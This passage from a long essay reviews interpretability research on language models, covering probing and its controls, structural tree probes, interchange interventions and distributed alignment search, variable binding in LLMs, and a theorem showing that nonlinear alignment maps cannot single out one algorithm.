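Hewitt and Liang also tried a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. It scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. The probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP did slightly better on the random control than on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real tags (97.2%) but lowered it to 80.6% on the random ones. Dropout,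 which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy, didn't reliably help.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) concluded that a good probe is selective. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue instead for always using the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing a word's vector reduces our uncertainty about its tag. Every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this view there is no difference between a probe that reads the structure and one that learns the task.

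Their argument then undermines probing itself. If a model never gives the same vector to words in two different sentences, which is very likely when vectors can vary continuously, then each sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence does, so we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about the model.

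The differences measured with imperfect probes were also modest. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on the type of grammatical link between two words in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should define and measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

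Their argument about information seems right, and it implies that mutual information can't distinguish formats. The arbitrary number 6 and the pair (fish, crab) contain the same information about who was eaten, as do [3, 1] and [1.8, 2.6]. Any difference in format has to appear in how easily the information can be extracted, which they left undefined.

They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although people learn vocabulary by memorising it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, so selectivity would have ranked it last, contradicting the study's other tests. The study questions the assumption that a model's vectors don't encode the control task because its tags are random. A word's random tag depends only on which word it is, and the vectors contain that information.

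Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract information from vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If she ignores the vectors, she needs about 5.5 bits per word to pick out one of the 45 tags, which comes to a little over 5,000 kilobits for the 950,000 words in the training set. If she uses a probe, she sends only what its predictions leave uncertain, but the bits needed to convey the probe also count toward the total.

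Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the representations, and they account for the probe's complexity in two ways. One code includes the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. The other trains a probe on 0.1% of the data, uses it to encode the labels of the next portion, and repeatedly retrains it on everything sent so far before encoding more. With this code, a regularity that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short message. The two codes gave closely matching results.

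Their test used ELMo's word vectors before any context has entered them. An MLP scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. The message lengths were 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while message length was always right. Message length also separated a trained network from an untrained one. On a similar tagging task, a probe scored 97.8% on the trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the message was 30% longer for the random version.

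Description length is the best of the three measures for questions about format, because it is shorter when the relation between vectors and labels is simpler. But it is a single number and doesn't identify the form of that relation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means only that the property is readable beyond memorisation. A control excludes only the shortcut that it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which of them recover the right answer when researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among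 states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by about 0.28 and 0.26 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The tree-distance probe

A part of speech belongs to a single word, but *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looks for the structure of whole sentences. In a dependency tree, links connect each word to the word it depends on. "Octopus" and "fish" both link to "ate", so each is one link from "ate" and they are two links from each other. Distance in the tree can differ greatly from distance in the sentence. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away.

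The probe is a single matrix B, the same for all sentences. To estimate the distance between words i and j, it takes the difference between their vectors, multiplies it by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training chooses B so that these squared distances come as close as possible to the number of links between the words. If B puts "ate" at [0, 0], "octopus" at [1, 0] and "fish" at [0, 1], the squared distance from "ate" to each of the other words is 1, and the squared distance between "octopus" and "fish" is 2, as in the tree. The squared distances match the link counts because the links are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up by Pythagoras's theorem.

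To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, then count how many links match the annotators' tree.

| Source of the tree | Links placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next one | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| Weighted averages of those vectors | 51.7% |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
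| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The comparison with the untrained layer matters most, because that layer mixes information from neighbouring words as ELMo's first layer does, but has learned nothing. The 17-point gap between them is due to training. The geometry is also compact, since using B to map the vectors into more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024. A second probe, which estimates a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences with BERT-large's layer 16, against 64.4% with the untrained layer.

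Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse better than their probe. But restricting the probe to one matrix makes the result informative about format, because it supports the specific claim that a linear map of the vectors places words at distances that match the tree. An accurate MLP would support only the vaguer claim that the tree can be recovered from the vectors in some way.

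Even so, tree distance doesn't distinguish subject from object, which is essential to systematicity. "The octopus ate the fish" and "the fish ate the octopus" have the same distances between "octopus", "ate" and "fish". Depth doesn't help, because both animals are one link below "ate" in each sentence. A model could therefore get a perfect score on both probes without its distances and depths recording who ate whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the probe wasn't designed to give the type or direction of a link, and proposes polar coordinates, which use angles as well as distances.

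The links come from a particular theory of grammar. Hewitt and Manning preferred distances partly because they avoid some contested decisions about which word in a phrase governs the others. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) studies this dependence on theory by using the probe to compare different ways of drawing the trees. This is a sensible response to Cummins's point that structure depends on how one divides up a domain, but it only compares schemes that linguists have already written down.

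Later researchers also questioned what distinguishes such a probe from a parser. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the main difference is the researcher's intent. It describes an alternative that learns the same kind of distance function but is trained to get the whole tree right rather than to match each distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) also questions whether a probe needs a special design, but holds that a probe should expose information rather than dig for it. As a control, *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) trains probes on randomly generated trees, which shows how well they can memorise structures unrelated to the sentences.

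Other work uses the probe to map models in more detail. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studies the transformed word vectors as well as the distances between them. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a separate 64-dimensional probe at each stage of a language model's processing and scores each grammatical relation separately. It describes the score as measuring how legible a relation is in a representation, which is more careful than saying that the model "knows" syntax.

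### The same score for two formats

A linear probe can learn to read the first letter of CA from either of its two codes. It needs weights (1, 0) for [3, 1], where each letter has its own slot, and (0.8, 0.6) for [1.8, 2.6], where both letters affect both numbers. With either code, it reads the first letter correctly for all nine pairs of the letters A, B and C.

The same holds for any code that we can mix and unmix with a matrix, because training can build the unmixing into the probe's weights. So we can't use a linear probe's accuracy to tell a concatenated code from a superposed one. The tree-distance probe has the same limitation, since B can absorb the unmixing. Penalising large weights doesn't help if the mixing is a rotation, because rotating the weights doesn't change their length. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

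A probe restricted to individual units separates the two codes. The first number of the concatenated code gives the first letter in all nine cases. In the rotated code, a probe that divides the first number into three ranges, one for each letter, gets at most seven of the nine right. One of Voita and Titov's methods is a rough version of this test, because it removes unneeded parts of the probe. For the real tags, the reduced probes still used between 406 and 750 of the 1,024 numbers in ELMo's vectors. This suggests that ELMo has no small group of units reserved for parts of speech.

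Such a result would matter to Fodor and McLaughlin, but not to a classicist who regards the vectors as hardware.

### What probes can separate

Probes can show whether a code preserves order. If a code just added the numbers for the two letters, the nine pairs would have only five different sums, so no probe, however large, could name the first letter correctly for more than five pairs. Reliably reading the order with a probe therefore rules out such codes.

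Probes can also distinguish a general rule from a list of unrelated codes, if the researcher withholds the right examples from training. If each sentence has an arbitrary code, a probe can't identify the eater in a sentence it wasn't trained on.

Probes can also separate linear from non-linear codes, but only with care. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and carry everything they have read in a single vector. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them. Their vectors had between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size repeated at least 95% of new sequences without error.

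The largest networks stored each position in its own linear subspace. The smallest used the same directions for every position and marked the position by magnitude. In a letter version of this scheme, A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the second letter counts a tenth as much as the first, so CA becomes 3.1 and AC becomes 1.3. The first letter is easy to read because all codes that start with C are above 3. The second is harder because the codes that end in A are 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, with other codes between them. A linear probe names the second letter correctly in at most five of the nine pairs. To do better, a probe has to identify the first letter, subtract its value and examine what is left.

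The small GRUs decode their vectors in this way. Each symbol the network outputs becomes its next input, which lets it remove that symbol from the vector, so the next largest one stands out. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. They think small networks use it because giving every symbol in every position its own direction would require nearly 300 directions in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions.

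In the letter version, 3.1 is still a tensor product representation. Its role vectors, [1] and [0.1], are linearly dependent because each has only one number, so no linear step can unbind the letters. No information is lost, though, because there are only three possible letters. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a network lacks fillers and roles.

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on networks with 64 numbers per vector. For comparison, they trained networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs. These networks can't peel, and they learned linear codes.

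| Probe | Networks with output feedback | Networks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| Onion (identifies a symbol, subtracts it, repeats) | 97% | 96% |

The second column is the essential control because it shows that a linear probe can succeed at this size when the code is linear. The 1% therefore reflects the code, not a weak probe. The evidence for a non-linear format is that the onion probe succeeds where the linear probe fails. The onion probe's success alone would show little, since it also decodes linear codes well.

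In the dispute over powerful probes, Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best available probe, but here the MLP, though non-linear, did hardly better than the linear probe. The probe that worked was built on the right hypothesis, which the researchers found by noticing that the small networks gradually closed the gates that let new input into the vector.

They also checked that the networks use this code. To replace one symbol with another, they added the difference between the two symbols' vectors, scaled for that symbol's position. With 64 numbers per vector, the network repeated the altered sequence correctly 87% of the time. When they instead assumed linear subspaces, the replacements worked at most 1% of the time.

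Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that onion codes suit reading a sequence in order but not looking up arbitrary items. They suspect that large language models might still use something similar, because these models must fit a huge number of features into relatively small vectors. A researcher who used only the linear probe and the MLP might have concluded that the small GRUs had lost the sequence, even though they could repeat it almost perfectly.

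## What causal interventions show about constituents

Decoding a letter from a vector with a probe doesn't show whether the network uses that letter. Csordás and colleagues answered that question for their small GRUs by editing the vectors and checking what the networks then repeated. An interchange intervention is a more systematic edit of this kind, in which the replacement value comes from running the same network on a different input.

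Suppose a network encodes a pair of letters in the slanted code and then writes the pair out. If we suspect that it keeps the first letter as a separate variable, we can test this in four steps.

1. Run the network on a base input, CA, and record its internal vector, [1.8, 2.6].
2. Run it on a source input, BB, and record that vector, [0.4, 2.8].
3. Return to the base run and replace the part of the vector that we think holds the first letter with the same part of the source vector.
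4. Let the network finish from the altered vector. If we are right, it writes BA, with the first letter from the source and the second from the base.

The result depends on what we choose in step 3. If we think each letter has its own unit, we copy the source's first number and get [0.4, 2.6]. Unbinding this vector gives 1.88 and 1.84, which are both closest to B, so the network outputs BB. The second letter has changed along with the first, so our hypothesis was wrong.

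To test whether the first letter is encoded as the vector's position along [0.8, 0.6], we convert both vectors to positions along the slanted directions, [0.8, 0.6] and [−0.6, 0.8], before swapping. CA has positions 3 and 1, and BB has 2 and 2. Replacing CA's 3 with BB's 2 gives 2 and 1, which converts back to 2 × [0.8, 0.6] + 1 × [−0.6, 0.8] = [1.0, 2.0], the code for BA. The swap changes only the first letter, even though both numbers in the vector change.

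Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. Nine pairs of letters give 81 combinations of base and source. Swapping along the slanted direction works for all 81, so its IIA is 100%. Swapping the first number works for only 33, or 41%, and in 21 of those the base and source had the same first letter, so the output was not supposed to change.

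### Distributed alignment search

We knew the right directions for the letter code because we built it, but researchers have to find them in a trained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions from the results of the swaps.

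1. The researchers write down an algorithm for the task, with named intermediate variables such as "first letter".
2. They choose a layer of the network and decide how many dimensions each variable gets.
3. They generate many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
4. They keep the network's weights fixed and train an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the vectors (and may also reflect them) without changing any length or angle. Training adjusts the matrix until swaps along the rotated directions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.
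5. They report the IIA.

The trained matrix and the assignment of directions to variables together form an alignment map, which matches parts of the network's state to variables of the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers propose the algorithm first and then look for it in the network.

Large vectors usually contain more than the variables being studied. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) therefore describes DAS with an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. The original DAS needs a manual search for the number of dimensions each variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with Boundless DAS, which learns the boundaries between variables along with the rotation.

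Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does. It is "false" for A, B, C, C, where only one does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found directions in the first layer for both intermediate results, with an IIA of 100%. When the researchers allowed only groups of whole units, their best search reached 60%, and the whole-unit alignment closest to the learned one reached 73%. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps DAS trained on.

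Comparing interventions on rotated directions with interventions on whole units gives some evidence about format, because it separates the plain letter code from the slanted one, as a probe restricted to single units does. In this network, the two results did not occupy separate units, though each had its own direction.

A subspace can have a perfect IIA for a variable without storing that variable. In their other experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation inside that subspace split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of 98%, so the subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them. The same check on the equality network had an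 IIA of 51%, which is chance, so that network does seem to have computed whether the two objects match without keeping the objects themselves.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. The search did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layers were far larger than the input. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence when DAS has a large space to search, and mathematical results on unrestricted alignment maps make this concern much more serious.

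### Slots, pointers and graded links

Language models have to keep track of who lives where and who ate what, which researchers call binding. They could do this with slots, pointers or graded associations. A slot is a place reserved for a role, such as the eater, and holds whatever item fills that role. A pointer identifies where to find the item, as a page number does. A graded association is a link of varying strength, so an item can be linked mostly to its true partner and slightly to that partner's neighbours. Classical machines use slots and pointers, while graded associations are a better fit for Millière's idea of fuzzy variable binding.

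Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's language model LLaMA-30b short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect him with Thailand. They hypothesized that the model adds one vector, which serves as a tag, to its representations of both "Alice" and "France", and a different one to its representations of "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer, it would find the country with the same tag as the person.

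They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. Then they added the difference to the vectors for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. This should exchange the countries' tags and leave the countries unchanged. The model's accuracy on the original text fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had reversed the pairs. Exchanging the people's tags instead had the same effect, and exchanging both sets brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

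The tags also work outside the task that produced them. On texts with three people and three countries, where chance is 33%, the model scored 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from one about biographies. On one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism that doesn't involve tags.

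These tags look like pointers in that they contain nothing about the country and serve only to find it, but they match by degrees, whereas a pointer in a computer either matches an address or doesn't. In the smaller LLaMA-13b, weighted sums of tags also worked as tags, and accuracy dropped towards 50% when two tags were close together.

Adding vectors can bind a tag to a country here because every token has its own vector. "France" plus the first tag is in one vector and "Thailand" plus the second is in another, so the two countries don't mix. Adding the codes for "octopus" and "fish" together, by contrast, loses their order. The transformer's row of token vectors preserves some of the classical arrangement of the written input sentence without any learning.

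### A transformer that runs programs

Researchers can see how binding develops if they train the model themselves. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. Lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" assign values to variables, and the model has to give the value of the variable named in the last line. To find the value of z, it has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8 and ignore other chains.

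At first the model guessed digits and got about 12% right. It then jumped to 56% by favouring numbers from the first two lines, where the answer often was. Much later it learned to follow chains, and it finally scored above 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen.

To trace the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain of assignments and copied the resulting vectors, one place at a time, into the model's run on the original program. If a copied vector made the model output the new number, that place carried the value. In successive layers, the places that carried the value moved along the chain, from the right-hand side of one assignment to that of the next. In programs with four steps, however, the signal disappeared after the second step, so this pattern doesn't cover every case.

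They also looked for separate subspaces for the variable's value and name. Classifiers picked out 10 directions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the letter. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs produced the predicted answer 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the letter directions did so 87.08% of the time.

Of all these experiments, this one shows the structure most like slots. The token vector at the end of a line works like a small record with one field for a name and another for a value, and attention heads copy the value to the record where it is needed. But the fields are directions, not groups of units. The model also kept its old shortcut when the answer was on the first line. For those programs, changing an early vector at the end of the program still altered the output in over 80% of cases, so the model was not following the chain. A researcher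 who tested only those programs would have found no chain-following.

### Three ways to find the same item

Tests with two or three items may make binding look simpler than it is. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models up to 20 pairs in sentences such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", then asked what one person loves. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ran all ten tasks on two of them.

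A model could find Tim's drink by remembering that Tim is in the fourth pair, by looking for the item bound to Tim, or by following a pointer directly to "tea". All three methods give the right answer, so the researchers designed a source text to tell them apart. It reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann. They copied the vector at the last token of this text into the model's run on the original text, which asked about Tim.

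| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing relevant | tea |

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the positional mechanism dominated when it indicated a pair at the beginning or end of a 20-pair list. When it indicated a pair in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items near the indicated position, and items farther away were less common. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms favoured a single pair.

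A vector that already contained the answer "pie" would give the same result as a pointer to it, so the reflexive mechanism needs a further check. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the original text. Copying the vector at the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod". Copying it one layer later did, which shows the model could give that answer once it had fetched the word. At the earlier layer, the vector evidently held a pointer to a word that the original text didn't contain.

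This account can be written as a formula that adds a bell curve around the indicated position to two sharp peaks for the other mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's probabilities for the next word. A theory with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from assuming that every pair is equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position lowered the full formula's score to 0.85.

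So one model uses a graded association, a pointer and a search by name at the same time. The spread around the middle positions is the sort of departure that limitivism predicts, because it affects the output and grows with the number of items. A classicist could blame limited memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn do for people's trouble with long sentences, but an exact description of the binding doesn't capture the pattern of the errors, so a theory of this model has to include the graded association.

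### Abstract variables

In the binding tasks, the model can find each item in the text. Abstract rules also require it to represent a role that no particular word expresses. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B triples of arbitrary words that followed either the pattern ABA or the pattern ABB. After two complete triples, the model had to finish a third, and it did so correctly 95% of the time.

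To find where the model represents "A" and "B", Yang and colleagues paired texts in which the same word played different roles. The last word is an A in "lamp rock lamp" and a B in "rock lamp lamp". If copying the activity at that word from one text to the other changes the model's answer, the activity must carry the role, since the word is the same. By copying the outputs of attention heads one at a time, they found three groups of heads. Heads in early layers convert words into roles, heads in middle layers predict the next role, and heads in late layers fetch the word that has that role. Disabling the heads in any one group soon drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers did so only when almost all the heads in the model were disabled.

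The final step looks like a pointer, because the model first selects "the B of this triple" and then retrieves the word. But the outputs of the first two groups also contained some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the model implements only an approximate version of this procedure. They suggest that this information might explain why language models, like people with the card problem, reason better about some contents than others.

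Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a simpler version of the same task. They averaged the vectors at the last word separately for the ABA and ABB examples. Then they subtracted one average, added the other, and measured how often the network switched to the answer that the other rule requires. This "flip rate" depended strongly on how varied the training data was.

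| What they varied | Least varied | Flip rate | Most varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 200,000 | 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 10,000 | near 100% |
| Rules (with 100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always play the same role in training | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The last row shows that interventions can reveal differences between networks that do equally well on a behavioural test. On new problems like those in training, the networks scored near the maximum in every condition, but only some of them had a role representation that researchers could exchange. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks that had learned fixed roles also failed when the test reversed those roles.

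These transformers developed heads that assign roles, but not the other two groups of heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. Instead, the transformers seem to keep the two words of the incomplete triple in separate subspaces and rotate those subspaces for one rule but not the other, which moves the correct word to where the output layer reads it. This combines slots with an operation on the whole vector, like the one in Chalmers's network. The evidence for the rotation comes from plotting the vectors and training probes on them, so it is weaker than the evidence for the roles.

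Li and Webb repeated the role exchange on a network without attention, which combines the whole text into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Every unit in its hidden layers can respond to every word. The flip rate was 100% in all five runs, as it was for the transformer, which has a separate vector for each token. The flip rate therefore detects a variable that the network uses, but it doesn't show whether the network keeps the words apart. Li and Webb leave open how this second network implements the mechanism.

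### Can an absent part be a cause?

Fodor and McLaughlin argue that only parts that occur can be causes, which would mean that the two numbers in the slanted code cause the output and the letter C does not. Interchange interventions show that when researchers change the vector to what it would be if B replaced C, the network behaves as if B had replaced C. This result has two possible interpretations.

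On the first reading, the experiments refute the argument even though the parts don't occur. No unit in the slanted code has a fixed state for an initial C. The first number, for example, is 1.8 for CA, 1.2 for CB and 0.6 for CC. Yet the first letter affects the output by the usual standard in causal modelling, under which a variable is a cause if changing it while holding the others fixed changes the effect. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the experimenter really changed two numbers. But all symbols have their effects through whatever they are made of. That reply would also imply that written words have no effects, since an experimenter who replaces "fish" with "crab" really moves ink.

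On the second reading, the parts do occur, but the 1990 test checked the wrong place for them. Both numbers in the vector vary across CA, CB and CC, but its position along [0.8, 0.6] is always 3. The same state therefore occurs whenever C comes first, and later processing responds to it. Lovering and Pavlick note that Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves describe classical machines causally: "change the symbols and the system behaves quite differently". A successful swap meets that description. Geiger and colleagues take a similar view of their equality network, writing that it differs from the symbolic algorithm only in a way that is "one of implementation". Classicists who accept this can count such networks as classical machines with unusual hardware.

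The second reading has two difficulties. First, the vector doesn't determine its own parts, because [1.8, 2.6] is also 1.8 × [1, 0] plus 2.6 × [0, 1]. Second, the slanted directions are special only because of how later layers use the vector, whereas the word "fish" is on the page whether or not anyone reads it. A classicist can answer that a mark on a page, too, is a symbol only for a system that treats it as one.

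The other difficulty is that classical constituents have to be the same in different roles, since that is how they explain why a thinker who can have one of the octopus thoughts can have the other. In the slanted code, C's contribution differs by a quarter turn between the first position and the second. Swapping first letters between inputs doesn't test whether a network treats these two versions as the same letter. A better test would take C from the second position of one input, apply the quarter turn and insert it into the first position of another. Feng and Steinhardt's experiment comes close to this. After they exchanged the tags, the vector for "France" kept its code for the country and the model connected it with Bob, so the same code worked in two bindings.

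Lovering and Pavlick tried to make the dispute testable by turning Fodor's 1998 conditions for concepts into tests of a working system. Their images belong to 18 classes with invented names, each defined by a layout, a shape and an outline. A "dax", for example, has ovals in a horizontal row with clean outlines. They trained classifiers to name the class, and probes to detect the layout, shape and outline, from the vectors of five image models. To test for causation, they removed the direction that best revealed the layout. If the layout is a constituent of "dax" that causes the label, the classifier should be unable to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout.

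After the removal, the probes could hardly detect the layout but still detected the shape and outline. But the classifier still distinguished layouts far better than chance for all five models. When the researchers removed more directions, performance fell on everything.

One explanation is that the models have a separate symbol for each whole class, and the classifier uses that symbol instead of its parts. To test this, Lovering and Pavlick checked whether the probes' mistakes predicted the classifier's at each layer. The overall error rates were similar, but for most models the mistakes on individual images matched only at the last layer, which leaves the question open. Another possible explanation is that the removal method deletes only what a linear probe can find. Their classes also don't have ordered parts, so even a positive result wouldn't show how a system distinguishes the octopus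 that eats from the one that is eaten.

The result is still a useful warning, because both readings assume that the network uses the part the researchers found, and here it probably didn't. When a swap does produce the predicted output, that assumption is much safer, and Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that mixed parts can't be causes looks wrong. Such parts count as present if a part needs only a recurring state with its own effects, rather than units of its own. This looser standard seems better, because the causal argument was the main reason for demanding presence. But under it the classicists lose their objection to Smolensky, since his vectors can meet it too.

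The second standard works best when swaps almost always succeed, as in the equality network. In the middle of a 20-pair list, the positional signal in Gemma doesn't distinguish one pair from its neighbours clearly enough to determine which position the model has represented. A symbol either occurs or it doesn't, so the claim that the model contains a symbol for "the ninth pair" is at best an approximation.

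## Why a successful alignment does not single out one algorithm

If the swaps in an interchange intervention produce the outputs that a proposed algorithm predicts, the algorithm describes the network correctly for those swaps, but other algorithms may describe it equally well.

The equality task from the first DAS experiments gives a small example. The answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares two circuits for a simplified version of the task. The first circuit checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second checks whether the first pair matches, computes the answer directly from all four objects, and copies that answer to its output.

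| First pair matches | Second pair matches | First circuit stores | Second circuit stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| yes | no | yes, no | yes, no |
| no | yes | no, yes | no, no |
| no | no | no, no | no, yes |

Each state of one circuit corresponds to exactly one state of the other. The second pair matches whenever the second circuit's two stored values agree, so we can convert those values into the first circuit's. Geiger and colleagues call this a translation. Every intervention has the same effect in the translated model as in the original, provided that we translate the intervention too. If we allow translations, we can't say that the second circuit lacks a variable for the second pair.

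*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. It calls such problems non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits several answers.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* how bad the problem becomes when the alignment map can be any reversible function. DAS uses rotations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, doesn't require them. A swap works as before, except that a reversible map φ replaces the rotation, and its inverse φ⁻¹ converts the result back into a state the network can use.

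Let N(b, s) be the network's output after such a swap from source s into base b, and A(b, s) the algorithm's output after the same swap. By the theorem, if five conditions hold, then for any algorithm we choose there is some φ that makes N(b, s) = A(b, s) for every b and s.

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a list, even an endless one. Texts satisfy this condition.
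2. Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy this with probability 1.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, there is some state that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
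5. The network solves the task.

According to the theorem, swaps can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. The theorem applies only if the algorithm also solves the task, so it doesn't imply that a network implements computations that give wrong answers.

A variant of the earlier lookup process shows how the proof works. Suppose a network reads a pair of letters and writes it out again. It numbers the nine pairs of A, B and C from 1 to 9 in an arbitrary order, with BA as 2, CA as 4 and BB as 7. Its state is the pair's number followed by 0, so CA is [4, 0] and BB is [7, 0], and later layers use only the first number. Nothing in these states stands for the first letter, but we can still build a map that makes every swap of the first letter succeed.

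1. For ordinary states, φ copies the pair's number into both positions, so CA becomes [4, 4] and BB becomes [7, 7]. Either position now identifies the whole pair.
2. To put BB's first letter into CA, we replace the first position and get [7, 4], which no input produces.
3. The 7 identifies the source as BB and the 4 identifies the base as CA, so the algorithm's answer is BA.
4. We define φ⁻¹ so that it turns [7, 4] into [2, 74]. Later layers read the 2 and write BA. They ignore the 74, which only keeps this state different from all the others.

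If we do this for all 72 combinations of two different pairs, the IIA is 100%. The network still has no representation of the first letter, because the map alone combines B with A. The same trick would work for an algorithm that stores the second letter, or one that checks whether the letters are the same.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because different inputs produce different states, φ can give each state a different value in every position, as in step 1. Condition 3 supplies the states for step 4. A small enough change to a vector doesn't change the network's answer, so each answer is produced by a region of states, which contains more states than the countable list of swaps can use up. Condition 5 covers runs without a swap, where φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network must produce the right answer on its own.

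### Maps that researchers can train

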